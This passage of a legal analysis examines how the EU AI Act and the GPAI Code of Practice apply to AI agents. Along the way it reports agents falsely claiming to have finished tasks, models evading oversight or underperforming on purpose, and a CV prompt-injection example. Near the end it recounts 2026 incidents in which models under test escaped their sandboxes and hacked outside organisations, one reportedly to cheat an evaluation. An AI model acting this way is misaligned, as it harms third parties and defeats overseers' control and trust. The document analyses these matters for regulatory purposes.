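The office assistant became high-risk by producing a list of names. A coding agent with full access to a software company's customer record servers is not high-risk, because writing and running code is not a use listed in Annex III. This is true even though one mistaken command from the agent could erase the records of thousands of people.

The closest high-risk heading for a coding agent that maintains a database is critical infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. But the heading covers only safety components, a term the European Commission interprets narrowly here. The system must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm to people or physical damage to property, and a member state must have formally identified the organisation using it as critical. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing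 centre qualifies, but one that manages the centre's trouble tickets does not. The coding agent is much closer to the ticket system.

The coding agent would be hard to classify as high-risk under the new definition of a safety component, which also includes components whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". A database is a kind of property, but the Commission's draft concerns physical damage, and a coding agent is usually a tool for working on a product, not a component of it. The case for high-risk status would be stronger for an agent that runs inside the control software of a waterworks, where a mistake could endanger people who drink the water.

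There is a reasonable case for treating the two agents differently. An applicant whom an agent ranks unfairly may lose a job without ever learning why, and had no say in choosing it. A company that loses its database finds out quickly, chose the agent, and could have kept backups. The case is weaker when the records belong to customers, who did not choose the agent either.

The agent would also stay in the same tier if the software company restricted it to a test copy of the database, even though this would remove most of the danger. If the vendor began advertising the agent for any task on a computer, the agent might well become high-risk under the Commission's draft, but only because customers could then use it for things like recruitment or credit scoring, not because it could delete the database.

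## What the Act requires of a high-risk agent, and of whom

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent on another company's model and sells it to employers. The agent reads applications, ranks them, arranges interviews with the best candidates and emails rejections to the rest. It is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants, so the Act's most demanding requirements will apply to it from December 2027. The software company, as the agent's provider, will mostly judge for itself whether the agent meets them, since the Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances.

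The requirements are written in general terms. The unfinished technical standards should make them more specific, and a provider that follows a standard the EU has officially cited will be presumed to comply. Until the standards are ready, much of the argument about agents concerns how broadly to interpret words such as "appropriate". Gardhouse and colleagues think most of the requirements suit agents badly. Nannini and colleagues think that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that providers need much more detail on how to comply.

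### Risk management and logging

Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. The recruitment agent's provider would have to consider whether the agent ranks women below equally qualified men. The provider would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the agent to choose which staff to dismiss.

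Gardhouse and colleagues think this duty suits agents better than most, because agents often fail only once they are in use. They give the example of German petrol stations' pricing algorithms, which colluded to raise margins. Testing one station's software before sale might well have found nothing wrong.

They object that Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. They argue that this leaves out harm from behaviour and interactions the provider did not foresee. That seems only partly right. A provider cannot reduce a risk that nobody has thought of, but Article 9 also requires regular review, and providers can often fix a newly discovered fault by changing the design, such as by taking a tool away from the agent. The limit matters more when several companies' agents cause harm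 together, because each provider can reply that its own product works as intended and that it has no way to fix the others.

Article 12 requires automatic logs that let people trace what a system did. This duty suits agents fairly well because the scaffolding already handles every tool call and can record it. Nannini and colleagues recommend recording which tools the agent used, with what permissions, on what data and with what result. They also recommend separating actions the user asked for from actions the agent chose.

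The log should not rely on the agent's own account. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A recruitment agent might likewise report inviting an applicant who never received an email.

Recording why the agent ranked someone low is much harder. The log can include the model's written reasoning, but Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations do not always match what shaped the model's behaviour. This matters to applicants because an employer that uses a high-risk system to help make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects must explain the system's role to the people affected. A good log would show that the agent read a CV and placed it thirty-first out of forty, but it might not show whether a two-year career break was the reason.

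### Human oversight

Under Article 14, the provider must design the agent so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, override or reverse its output, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build these controls into the agent or tell the employer what to put in place.

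Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and then halt or undo it. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, and restoring an earlier state requires a safe one to return to. Stopping the recruitment agent after it has emailed three hundred rejections does not recall those emails.

Nannini and colleagues add that an agent may work against its overseers. Its model may have learned to evade oversight from examples in its training text, or from reinforcement learning (training by reward) that happened to favor evasion. It might then do so even when its instructions forbid it. They therefore conclude that the controls must be outside the model.

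The Act's text is more flexible than the critics suggest. It requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and it requires overseers to have the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues infer that a person must approve an action in advance only where the provider's risk assessment shows that the action is irreversible and would otherwise leave an unacceptable risk.

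For the recruitment agent, this could mean letting it read and rank applications alone but holding the rejections until a recruiter approves them. Nannini and colleagues suggest suspending only the steps that depend on the held action, so the agent could keep arranging interviews. Such a checkpoint deals with most of the problem of irreversible actions without requiring anyone to follow the agent's reasoning in real time. It would work less well for an agent that is useful only because it acts faster than people can.

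The checkpoint provides oversight only if the reviewer actually considers each decision, which a recruiter who approves three hundred rejections in a minute cannot do. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act makes providers specify oversight measures without requiring deployers to carry them out. This looks overstated. As their article notes elsewhere, deployers must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. If the instructions say that a recruiter must approve each rejection, an employer that switches off the approval step is not following them. The employer must also assign oversight to competent, trained people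 with the authority to act. It is less clear that an employer must carry out elaborate measures, such as building its own monitoring system.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions.

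Accuracy presupposes a right answer, and some tasks don't have one. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Ranking applicants has the same problem, since no answer key shows who is the third-best of forty. The consistency requirement doesn't help much, because evaluators usually measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

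But the Act asks for "relevant" metrics and lets the provider choose them. The recruitment agent's provider could check whether the agent copies degrees correctly, whether a ranking changes when only the applicant's name does, and whether invitations reach the right people. None of these tests would show that a ranking is good, but they would catch many of the faults that harm applicants. However, a provider can also choose metrics on which its product does well. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the relevant standard offers general metrics and methods but no minimum accuracy a system must reach before it is sold.

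They consider robustness a better fit, because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions. But they object that the Act treats it narrowly, mentioning backup systems, fail-safe plans and, for systems that keep learning, the risk of biased outputs influencing later ones. On their reading, the requirement largely does not cover an agent that pursues its goal in an unintended way.

The wording supports a broader reading. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup systems are only one way a provider "may" achieve this. Recital 75 also mentions harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour that results from a system's limitations. The recruitment agent, told to produce a shortlist, might discard everyone with an employment gap because this shortens the list quickly. That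 is undesirable behaviour in the ordinary sense, and a court could reasonably treat it as a failure of robustness.

Prompt injection is a cybersecurity problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a job applicant could add a line in white text to a CV telling the agent to rank it first. The attacks listed in Article 15 include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes the doctored CV rather well, although Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the list covers familiar attacks, such as tampering with training data, and omits prompt injection. The article also requires more generally that systems resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their output.

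How a provider could fulfil that duty is less clear. Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. They say the provider should instead withhold the ability to delete files, just as an agent that summarises email should be able to read the inbox but not send email. This would stop a doctored CV from making the recruitment agent delete other people's applications, but the CV could still make the agent rank it higher, because the agent has permission to rank applications. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that current defences do not prevent attacks that stay within an agent's permissions.

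### When a changed agent needs a new assessment

A provider assesses its system before selling it, and a later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Much of what agents do does not count as a modification. Nannini and colleagues say that an agent can choose among documented tools, look up documents and adjust to what it learns within a session without being modified, provided that its provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. But if the provider retrained the recruitment agent's model on recruiters' past choices, and the original assessment had not covered this, the agent might well need a new assessment.

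The hardest case is an agent whose behaviour changes without anyone modifying it, which Nannini and colleagues call behavioural drift. The recruitment agent's rankings might shift as it accumulates memories of earlier hiring rounds. It might also start combining its tools in ways its provider never tested.

EU product law has no good way to deal with drift. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on the product rules that the AI Act builds on, treats a software change as substantial if it meets three conditions: it alters the product's functions in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into use. This test works for an update released on a particular day, but drift can't be dated that way. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the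 current framework.

Providers can use the exception for foreseen changes to manage the problem. A provider can decide in advance which tools the agent may use, how much it may remember and when to clear its memory, and then assess the agent within those limits. However, the limits would remove some of the adaptability that customers buy agents for.

Nannini and colleagues go further and claim that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently be placed on the EU market". They reason that a provider that can't tell whether its agent has left the assessed range can't show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging.

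The paper, published in April 2026, called this the current legal position, but the high-risk requirements were not due to apply for another four months, and the Omnibus has since postponed them. Until December 2027, they will not keep the recruitment agent off the market, however much its behaviour drifts.

The claim is more convincing as a prediction about December 2027, but it applies only to agents whose drift their providers cannot trace. Nannini and colleagues describe how to trace it. The provider saves regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compares its behaviour with the original assessment, and has a procedure for deciding when a difference is large enough to matter. A recruitment agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a memory that it clears after each vacancy could probably meet this standard with ordinary engineering.

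The claim is strongest for groups of agents that work together and keep long memories. Nannini and colleagues say nobody has yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift in such systems. They also cite a study by Rath, who found that the decline in the systems' behaviour was measurable but not steady, which makes it hard for existing monitoring tools to detect. Some providers may therefore have to choose between offering a less adaptable product and staying out of the high-risk uses.

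### Duties that do not depend on high-risk status

The bans in Article 5, including the one on harmful manipulation, apply to agents in every tier. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that gives financial or health advice and falls under an attacker's control. Each answer looks helpful, but over many conversations the agent stresses some facts, plays down others and picks moments when the user is vulnerable. A ban on manipulation is a sensible response, but enforcing it would require evidence from many exchanges. The bans also do not require a deployer to prepare for someone hijacking its agent.

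The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces would probably apply to a recruitment agent that judges how nervous or enthusiastic candidates seem in video interviews, and complying with the high-risk requirements would not exempt its provider.

Article 50(1) requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. It does not mention agents, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) discuss them at some length. The guidelines cover an agent if it can interact with the person instructing it or with anyone else while working, for example when making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating contracts. Coding agents are one of the examples listed.

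Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. When a provider can't know in advance whom its agent will meet, as is often the case, it must design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever the agent is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The law firm William Fry observes that this extends the duty to cases where interaction with a person is plausible, not only those where it is certain. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

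When the recruitment agent writes to a candidate about interview times, it must therefore say that it is an AI system acting for the employer. It need not if a recruiter properly reviews the message and sends it as the candidate's real correspondent, but it is not enough that a recruiter could step in. Calls between agents are exempt if their output is not meant to reach a person, so the exemption probably doesn't apply if the candidate uses a scheduling agent that passes the messages on to them.

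The duty in the guidelines to name the person behind the agent is useful, because a candidate who knows that a machine wrote an email still needs to know whom to complain to. But the duty has a weak basis in the Act, which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might decline to enforce this part of them.

The guidelines' formal status was also unsettled at first. A cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), says that they apply only after formal adoption in all languages, although the rules they explain took effect within two weeks. By November, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered them in 23 languages and described them as adopted, without giving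 a date.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the marking duty covers AI-written summaries but not source code, very short outputs such as captions, or messages between machines. The recruitment agent's summaries of applicants therefore probably need a mark, while most of a coding agent's work does not. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

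These rules require that people be told when they are dealing with AI. A separate duty requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Until that duty takes effect in December 2027, the AI Act entitles a candidate to know that AI wrote the rejection email, but not that AI chose whom to reject. Data-protection law may fill some of that gap.

### Model provider, agent provider and employer

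Three parties share responsibility for the recruitment agent: the model provider, the software company that builds the agent, and the employer that deploys it. The table lists their main tasks, as Gardhouse et al. and the European Commission describe them. It leaves out the extra duties for providers of the most capable models.

| Task | Model provider | Agent's provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
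| Managing risk | Explain what the model can and cannot do | Find and reduce risks throughout the agent's life | Monitor the agent and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or rights |
| Keeping records | Document the model | Build automatic logging into the agent | Keep the logs |
| Overseeing the agent | No specific duty | Build in controls or specify measures for the employer | Assign competent people with authority to act |
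| Checking data | Share information about training data | Examine the data for bias | Make sure the data it feeds in are suitably representative |
| Informing applicants | No specific duty | Make the agent identify itself as AI | Tell applicants that a high-risk system is in use and explain its role in decisions |

The most detailed proposal for dividing this work comes from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Its 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve*, by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, assigns measures to each party according to its expertise, resources and access to information. In a short talk about the report, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet gave the example of identifying risks: model providers map the broad ways harm could occur, parties further down the chain work out more specific scenarios, and deployers may do little more than fill in a form.

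For the recruitment agent, the model provider might identify discrimination as a general risk when language models evaluate people. The agent's provider would then test whether the agent's rankings disadvantage women or older applicants, and the employer would record which jobs it is filling and who is likely to apply. Staes-Polet places particular responsibility on model providers because they have the most money and technical expertise.

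This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it goes beyond what the Act clearly requires of each party. The report is also not independent support for the criticisms above, because Oueslati co-wrote both. The report concludes that the technical standards that would fill in the details "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents" (quoted in Nannini and colleagues).

### Where responsibility is unclear

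Each of the three parties lacks information that another has. The model provider knows how it trained the model but not how an employer will use it to hire people. The agent's provider knows what tools and instructions it added but may not know what was in the model's training data. The employer knows its vacancies and applicants but not how the agent arrives at a ranking.

The Act tries to solve this by requiring the provider of a general-purpose model to give those who build on it enough information for a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a model provider could meet this requirement by stating that the model performs well on many tasks and adding a few general warnings, and that the agent's provider has few ways to demand more.

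Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by Wilson and Caliskan, which found that screening CVs with language models disadvantaged applicants based on gender and race. The agent's provider must examine its data for bias, but it is unclear whether this covers only the data it used to adapt the model or also the data on which someone else originally trained it. Either way, the provider can test the finished agent. But if the bias comes from the model, the company that trained the model is best placed to remove it, and that company has no specific duty to make hiring fair.

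The employer's duties also depend on what kind of employer it is. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk system. Other private companies must do so only for certain uses in credit and insurance. A city council would have to do this assessment before using the recruitment agent, but a supermarket chain would not, however many applicants it had.

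Article 25 can also move responsibility from one company to another. This happens when a company gives a system a high-risk purpose, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The employer with the office assistant may have given it a high-risk purpose. If so, the employer would have all the duties in the third column of the table as well as those in the fourth.

Gardhouse and colleagues write that, under the 2026 amendment, the assistant's original provider would have to give the employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and how it fails, and allow targeted access for testing. This would largely solve the information problem, but the provider can avoid these duties with a clause that rules out high-risk adaptations.

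Many providers will want such a clause anyway, because under the Commission's draft guidelines it helps keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk tier. The clause could also protect the provider if an employer ignored it, because the employer would then be responsible for a high-risk system that it did not build and has no right to inspect. This is partly fair, since the employer disregarded a clear warning, but it does not help the applicants.

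The makers of the agent's tools are harder to fit into the Act's categories. Suppose the employer connects the recruitment agent to an online background-checking service. The service confuses an applicant with someone of the same name who has a criminal record, and the agent rejects the applicant. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies that supply tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. For these companies, the Act relies mainly on contracts with the provider of the high-risk system, and the AI Office may draw up voluntary model terms for those contracts. Here the employer chose the service, so the agent's provider may have no contract with it.

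Which company is responsible for the mistake may depend on the agent's documentation. If the provider listed this service among the tools it tested, it foresaw the connection and should have considered the risk of mistaken identity. If the provider limited the agent to other tools, the employer may have made a substantial modification by connecting this one, and so become the provider itself. If the provider wrote only that the agent "works with your existing software", each company could argue that the other was responsible.

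The AI Act gives the rejected applicant no right to sue over a breach, though other EU laws may. The applicant can ask the employer to explain the agent's part in the decision and can complain to a national authority. That authority would have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the agent, the background check or the way the employer connected them, using records that four companies hold.

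## Agents in the rules for the most capable models

The EU provisions that deal most directly with autonomy, tool use and scaffolding apply to the makers of the most capable models. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model has no duties under them. The provisions still matter for agents, because a dangerous ability or tendency in one model can appear in every agent that runs on it.

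### How a model comes to be classed as posing systemic risk

Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a GPAI model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from its training compute, and the Commission then decides.

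Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the count includes all computation meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training and fine-tuning. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on general training and another 3 × 10^24 on teaching the model to operate a web browser. The training for agent work brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Scaffolding, such as a connection to a payment system, adds nothing to the total, however much it lets the model do, because it involves no training.

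The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding", a reason for this power that bears directly on agents.

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. The one that matters for agents is point (e), which covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The other six concern the model's size, training data, computation, types of input and output, business users and end-users.

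The Commission's view that autonomy and tool use "can be decisive" is plausible for a model that is already close to the most advanced ones, but less plausible for a weak model. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and giving a weak model access to a bank account does not make it equivalent.

Point (e) is also slightly awkward to apply, because a model has no fixed set of tools. The same model may have a calculator in one company's agent and full control of a server in another's. The annex does not specify whether the Commission should consider the tools the provider supplies or those that customers add.

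A model can also attract regulatory attention simply because many businesses use it. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It is unclear whether the 10,000 includes businesses that buy an agent and never deal with the model's provider.

### The four risks every provider must assess

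The legal duties for models with systemic risk are brief, and their text does not mention autonomy, tools or scaffolding (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote as independent experts, sets out these duties in more detail.

The chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But these providers have to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, "the system architecture" and "other software into which the model may be integrated". They therefore have to think about agents, including those that other companies will build.

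A provider that signs the Code must identify the systemic risks from its model, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before it goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model. As the research centre CSET notes, providers must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps people carry out attacks with such weapons, or contributes to accidents.
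- **Loss of control:** people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Loss of control is the systemic risk closest to what worries people about agents. Samwald and colleagues list self-replication, deception, power-seeking and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among its possible causes. A recruitment agent with a broken stop button would not be a systemic risk, but a leading model that had learned to evade its overseers could be, because it might behave that way in thousands of different agents.

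The other three risks mostly concern people who misuse a model, but agents can make the misuse easier. The description of cyber offence, for example, mentions automated vulnerability discovery and "attack scaling". An agent that broke into many companies' servers while pursuing a harmless task could also count as cyber offence, since the description includes helping malicious actors but is not limited to it.

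Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Examples include major accidents and threats to privacy or economic security.

### Autonomy, tools and other AI systems

Samwald and colleagues also list possible sources of systemic risk. They distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its circumstances allow it to do). The table quotes the entries most relevant to agents and adds an example of each.

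| Type of source | Wording in the Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "capabilities to operate autonomously" | Working overnight without further instructions |
| Capability | "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" | Planning a month-long software project |
| Capability | "capabilities to use tools, including 'computer use'" | Filling in a web form by clicking and typing |
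| Propensity | "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" | Two pricing agents keeping prices high together |
| Propensity | "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" | Two coding agents undoing each other's changes |
| Affordance or context | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" | Permission to hand a task to a second agent |
| Affordance or context | "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" | No one approving payments |
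| Affordance or context | "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" | A buyer's agent bargaining with a seller's agent |

The European Commission's help page cites five of these eight entries as examples of how the rules take account of agents. It leaves out the two propensities and, oddly, the capability to use tools. Because the five are only examples, the omission probably means little.

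The entries are "potential" sources of systemic risk, which a provider considers when it identifies the risks its model poses. None of them requires a particular safeguard. A provider could conclude, for instance, that conflicts between agents do not amount to a systemic risk. In the report on the model that it sends to the AI Office, it would have to describe how it identified risks.

The chapter lists human oversight separately from the ability to work alone, which partly answers the objection that testing a model does not show how closely anyone supervises it in use. But for the four main risks, providers must define tiers "in terms of model capabilities", much as many developers do in their own policies, and they need not include anything else. Two equally capable models could therefore be in the same tier even if most agents built on one ask for approval and most built on the other do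 not. Supervision can still affect the final decision, because the provider must also consider what it learned from analysing the risks.

The entries on other AI systems are unusual in a legal code. Tech Policy Press' *A wakeup call for governance of multiagent AI interactions* calls the Code "a promising start" on these risks. It points out that agents considered safe have carried out cyberattacks by splitting them into innocuous-looking sub-tasks. Under the Code, each provider assesses its own model. If the agents in such an attack ran on models from three companies, each company might have tested its own carefully without anyone testing the combination. The chapter encourages providers to cooperate but does not require joint tests.

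### Testing with realistic scaffolding

A model that only answers questions may look much less dangerous than the same model with a terminal, internet access and several hours to work. Samwald and colleagues therefore require providers to test what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, for example by adapting its scaffolding and tools. The tests must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

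The chapter requires, at a minimum, that the tests draw out as much of the model's ability as the relevant malicious users could, and that they match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes any AI system the provider plans or is considering for the model. It also includes systems that already use similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out that people will use the new model in the same way.

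Suppose a provider knows that software companies run its current model in coding agents with access to live databases. When it tests the next model, it has to give the model comparable tools, perhaps on an isolated server, and see what it can do with them. Programming questions alone are not enough. The provider does not have to test every customer's agent, and it is looking for abilities such as attacking critical infrastructure, not for a tendency to delete one company's records.

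This is probably the chapter's most useful provision for agents because it is a requirement, while much of the rest only lists things to consider. It does not specify how similar the scaffolding must be to count as "equivalent". Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on autonomous tool use.

Agent builders will also keep improving their scaffolding after testing ends. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability. The provider must also update its report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include "access to additional tools" and a material change in how the model is built into AI systems. If the provider itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing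 the change.

The Act's rule on substantial modification of high-risk systems handles gradual drift poorly. The Code suits agents better in this respect because its test is whether the reasons for considering a model safe still apply, whoever or whatever caused the change.

However, the provider can react only to changes it knows about. A bank that gives its internal agent a new tool, for example, does not have to tell the model's provider. If the provider sells an agent built on its own model, it must monitor the model as part of that agent. For other companies' agents, it must consider the Code's suggested methods, which include user feedback, reporting channels and watching public forums, but it may choose which to use.

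### The only mention of agents

The chapter uses the word "agents" once, in Measure 5.1, which requires "appropriate" safety measures and gives eight examples. The seventh is "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification, special communication protocols and incident-monitoring tools. The chapter does not define "agent" or use the word "agentic". A search for either word would miss the provisions on tools, scaffolding and human oversight.

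*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains why such techniques might be useful. It argues that agents need shared systems outside the agents, as well as improvements to each agent's behaviour, because agents from different makers will have to deal with each other and with people. Websites rely on a shared system in much the same way when they use HTTPS, the protocol for secure connections. A system for agents could link an agent's actions to a person or company. If a scheduling agent booked fifty appointments at a clinic and kept none, the clinic could find out who was responsible.

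Providers do not have to develop any of this. The eight examples are alternatives, and a provider could satisfy Measure 5.1 by filtering its model's inputs and outputs, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. This flexibility is sensible because an identification system works only if other companies adopt it, and no single model provider can make them. But because building such a system is optional, no company is responsible for starting one.

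### Agents and harms outside these rules

An agent built on a GPAI model without systemic risk falls outside all of these provisions. The model's provider has only the basic duties for GPAI models and does not have to test whether the model can act autonomously or evade oversight. The Act assumes that less capable models are less dangerous, which is generally reasonable, but good scaffolding can make up some of the difference in capability, and smaller models improve as training methods do. The Commission can respond by designating a model as having systemic risk or by changing the threshold, and Article 51 requires it to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Both responses take time and can begin only after someone has noticed the problem.

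Companies that build agents on other companies' models are also outside these rules, even when the model is among the most capable. According to the European Commission, a company that adapts a model becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25, which very few companies could afford. Adding only tools, memory and a loop involves no training, so a company can turn a chatbot into an agent that runs unattended for days without becoming the model's provider.

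An agent's builder may still have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. But whether those rules apply depends on the agent's purpose, so the builder of a powerful general coding agent may have few duties under them or under the rules for the most capable models. The model's provider should have tested the model with similar tools, but no one has to assess the finished agent for systemic risk.

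Most agent failures are also too small to count as systemic risks. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A shop's agent refunding the wrong customers does not qualify, nor does a coding agent erasing one company's database.

Bias in hiring is a harder case. If thousands of recruitment agents run on the same model and it rates women lower than equally qualified men, the harm is certainly large. Samwald and colleagues list discrimination among the risks providers should consider and "discriminatory bias" among the sources of risk. But weaker models can be biased too, so the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. If the Commission accepted that argument, the provider would have no duty under these rules to correct the bias, even though it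 affects people across the EU.

The Code sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents. If a signatory learns that its model's involvement led to a person's death, even indirectly, it must report this within ten days. It has fifteen days to report serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment. These deadlines also apply when another company built the agent, so the signatory might have to report the erased database if the loss counts as serious harm to property. The AI Office would then know about the accident, but the rules for models would still not apply to the agent's builder.

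### Developers who have not signed

Not every major developer has signed the Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not listed, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

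Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply to every provider that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Publishing a model as open source does not remove these duties. A provider that neither follows the Code nor complies with an official European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission will assess. The AI Office can now enforce these duties.

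This is a good answer to the claim that a company can escape the rules by not signing, but it works less well for the rules on agents, because nearly all of their detail is in the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar pattern with malicious misuse, which receives relatively little attention in the Act but requires extensive precautions under the Code. If a company that has not signed tested its model without any tools, the Commission could not simply cite the Code's requirement that tests match expected use. It would have to argue that the tests fall short of Article 55, which requires evaluation methods "reflecting the state of the art".

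That argument would probably succeed for a model that customers mainly use in agents. The Code calls for the company's competitors to test with tools, and the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply. The company would have more room to dispute details, such as how closely its test tools must resemble its customers' tools or when a new tool requires a new assessment.

Signatories don't get complete certainty either, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to Bertuzzi, they can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

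## Whether the Act reaches agents that are still being tested

Testing a model with realistic tools carries risks. In 2026, models under test at four developers got out of their test environments and into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such accidents, because it mainly regulates products on the market. The duty to manage systemic risk probably covers the development of a model that a company later sells in the EU. The AI Office's powers before the sale are much less clear.

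### The 2026 incidents

The first case to become public was OpenAI's. In July, two of its models, including its flagship Sol, left a secure test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did so to cheat on the evaluation. The breach also affected customers in the EU, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

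Anthropic began to disclose similar incidents on 30 July. Its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), the company explained that the models had been told the test was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

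In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing". On 18 September, Google confirmed that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that, according to Google, the model had treated this access as part of the evaluation.

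### Product law and the research exemption

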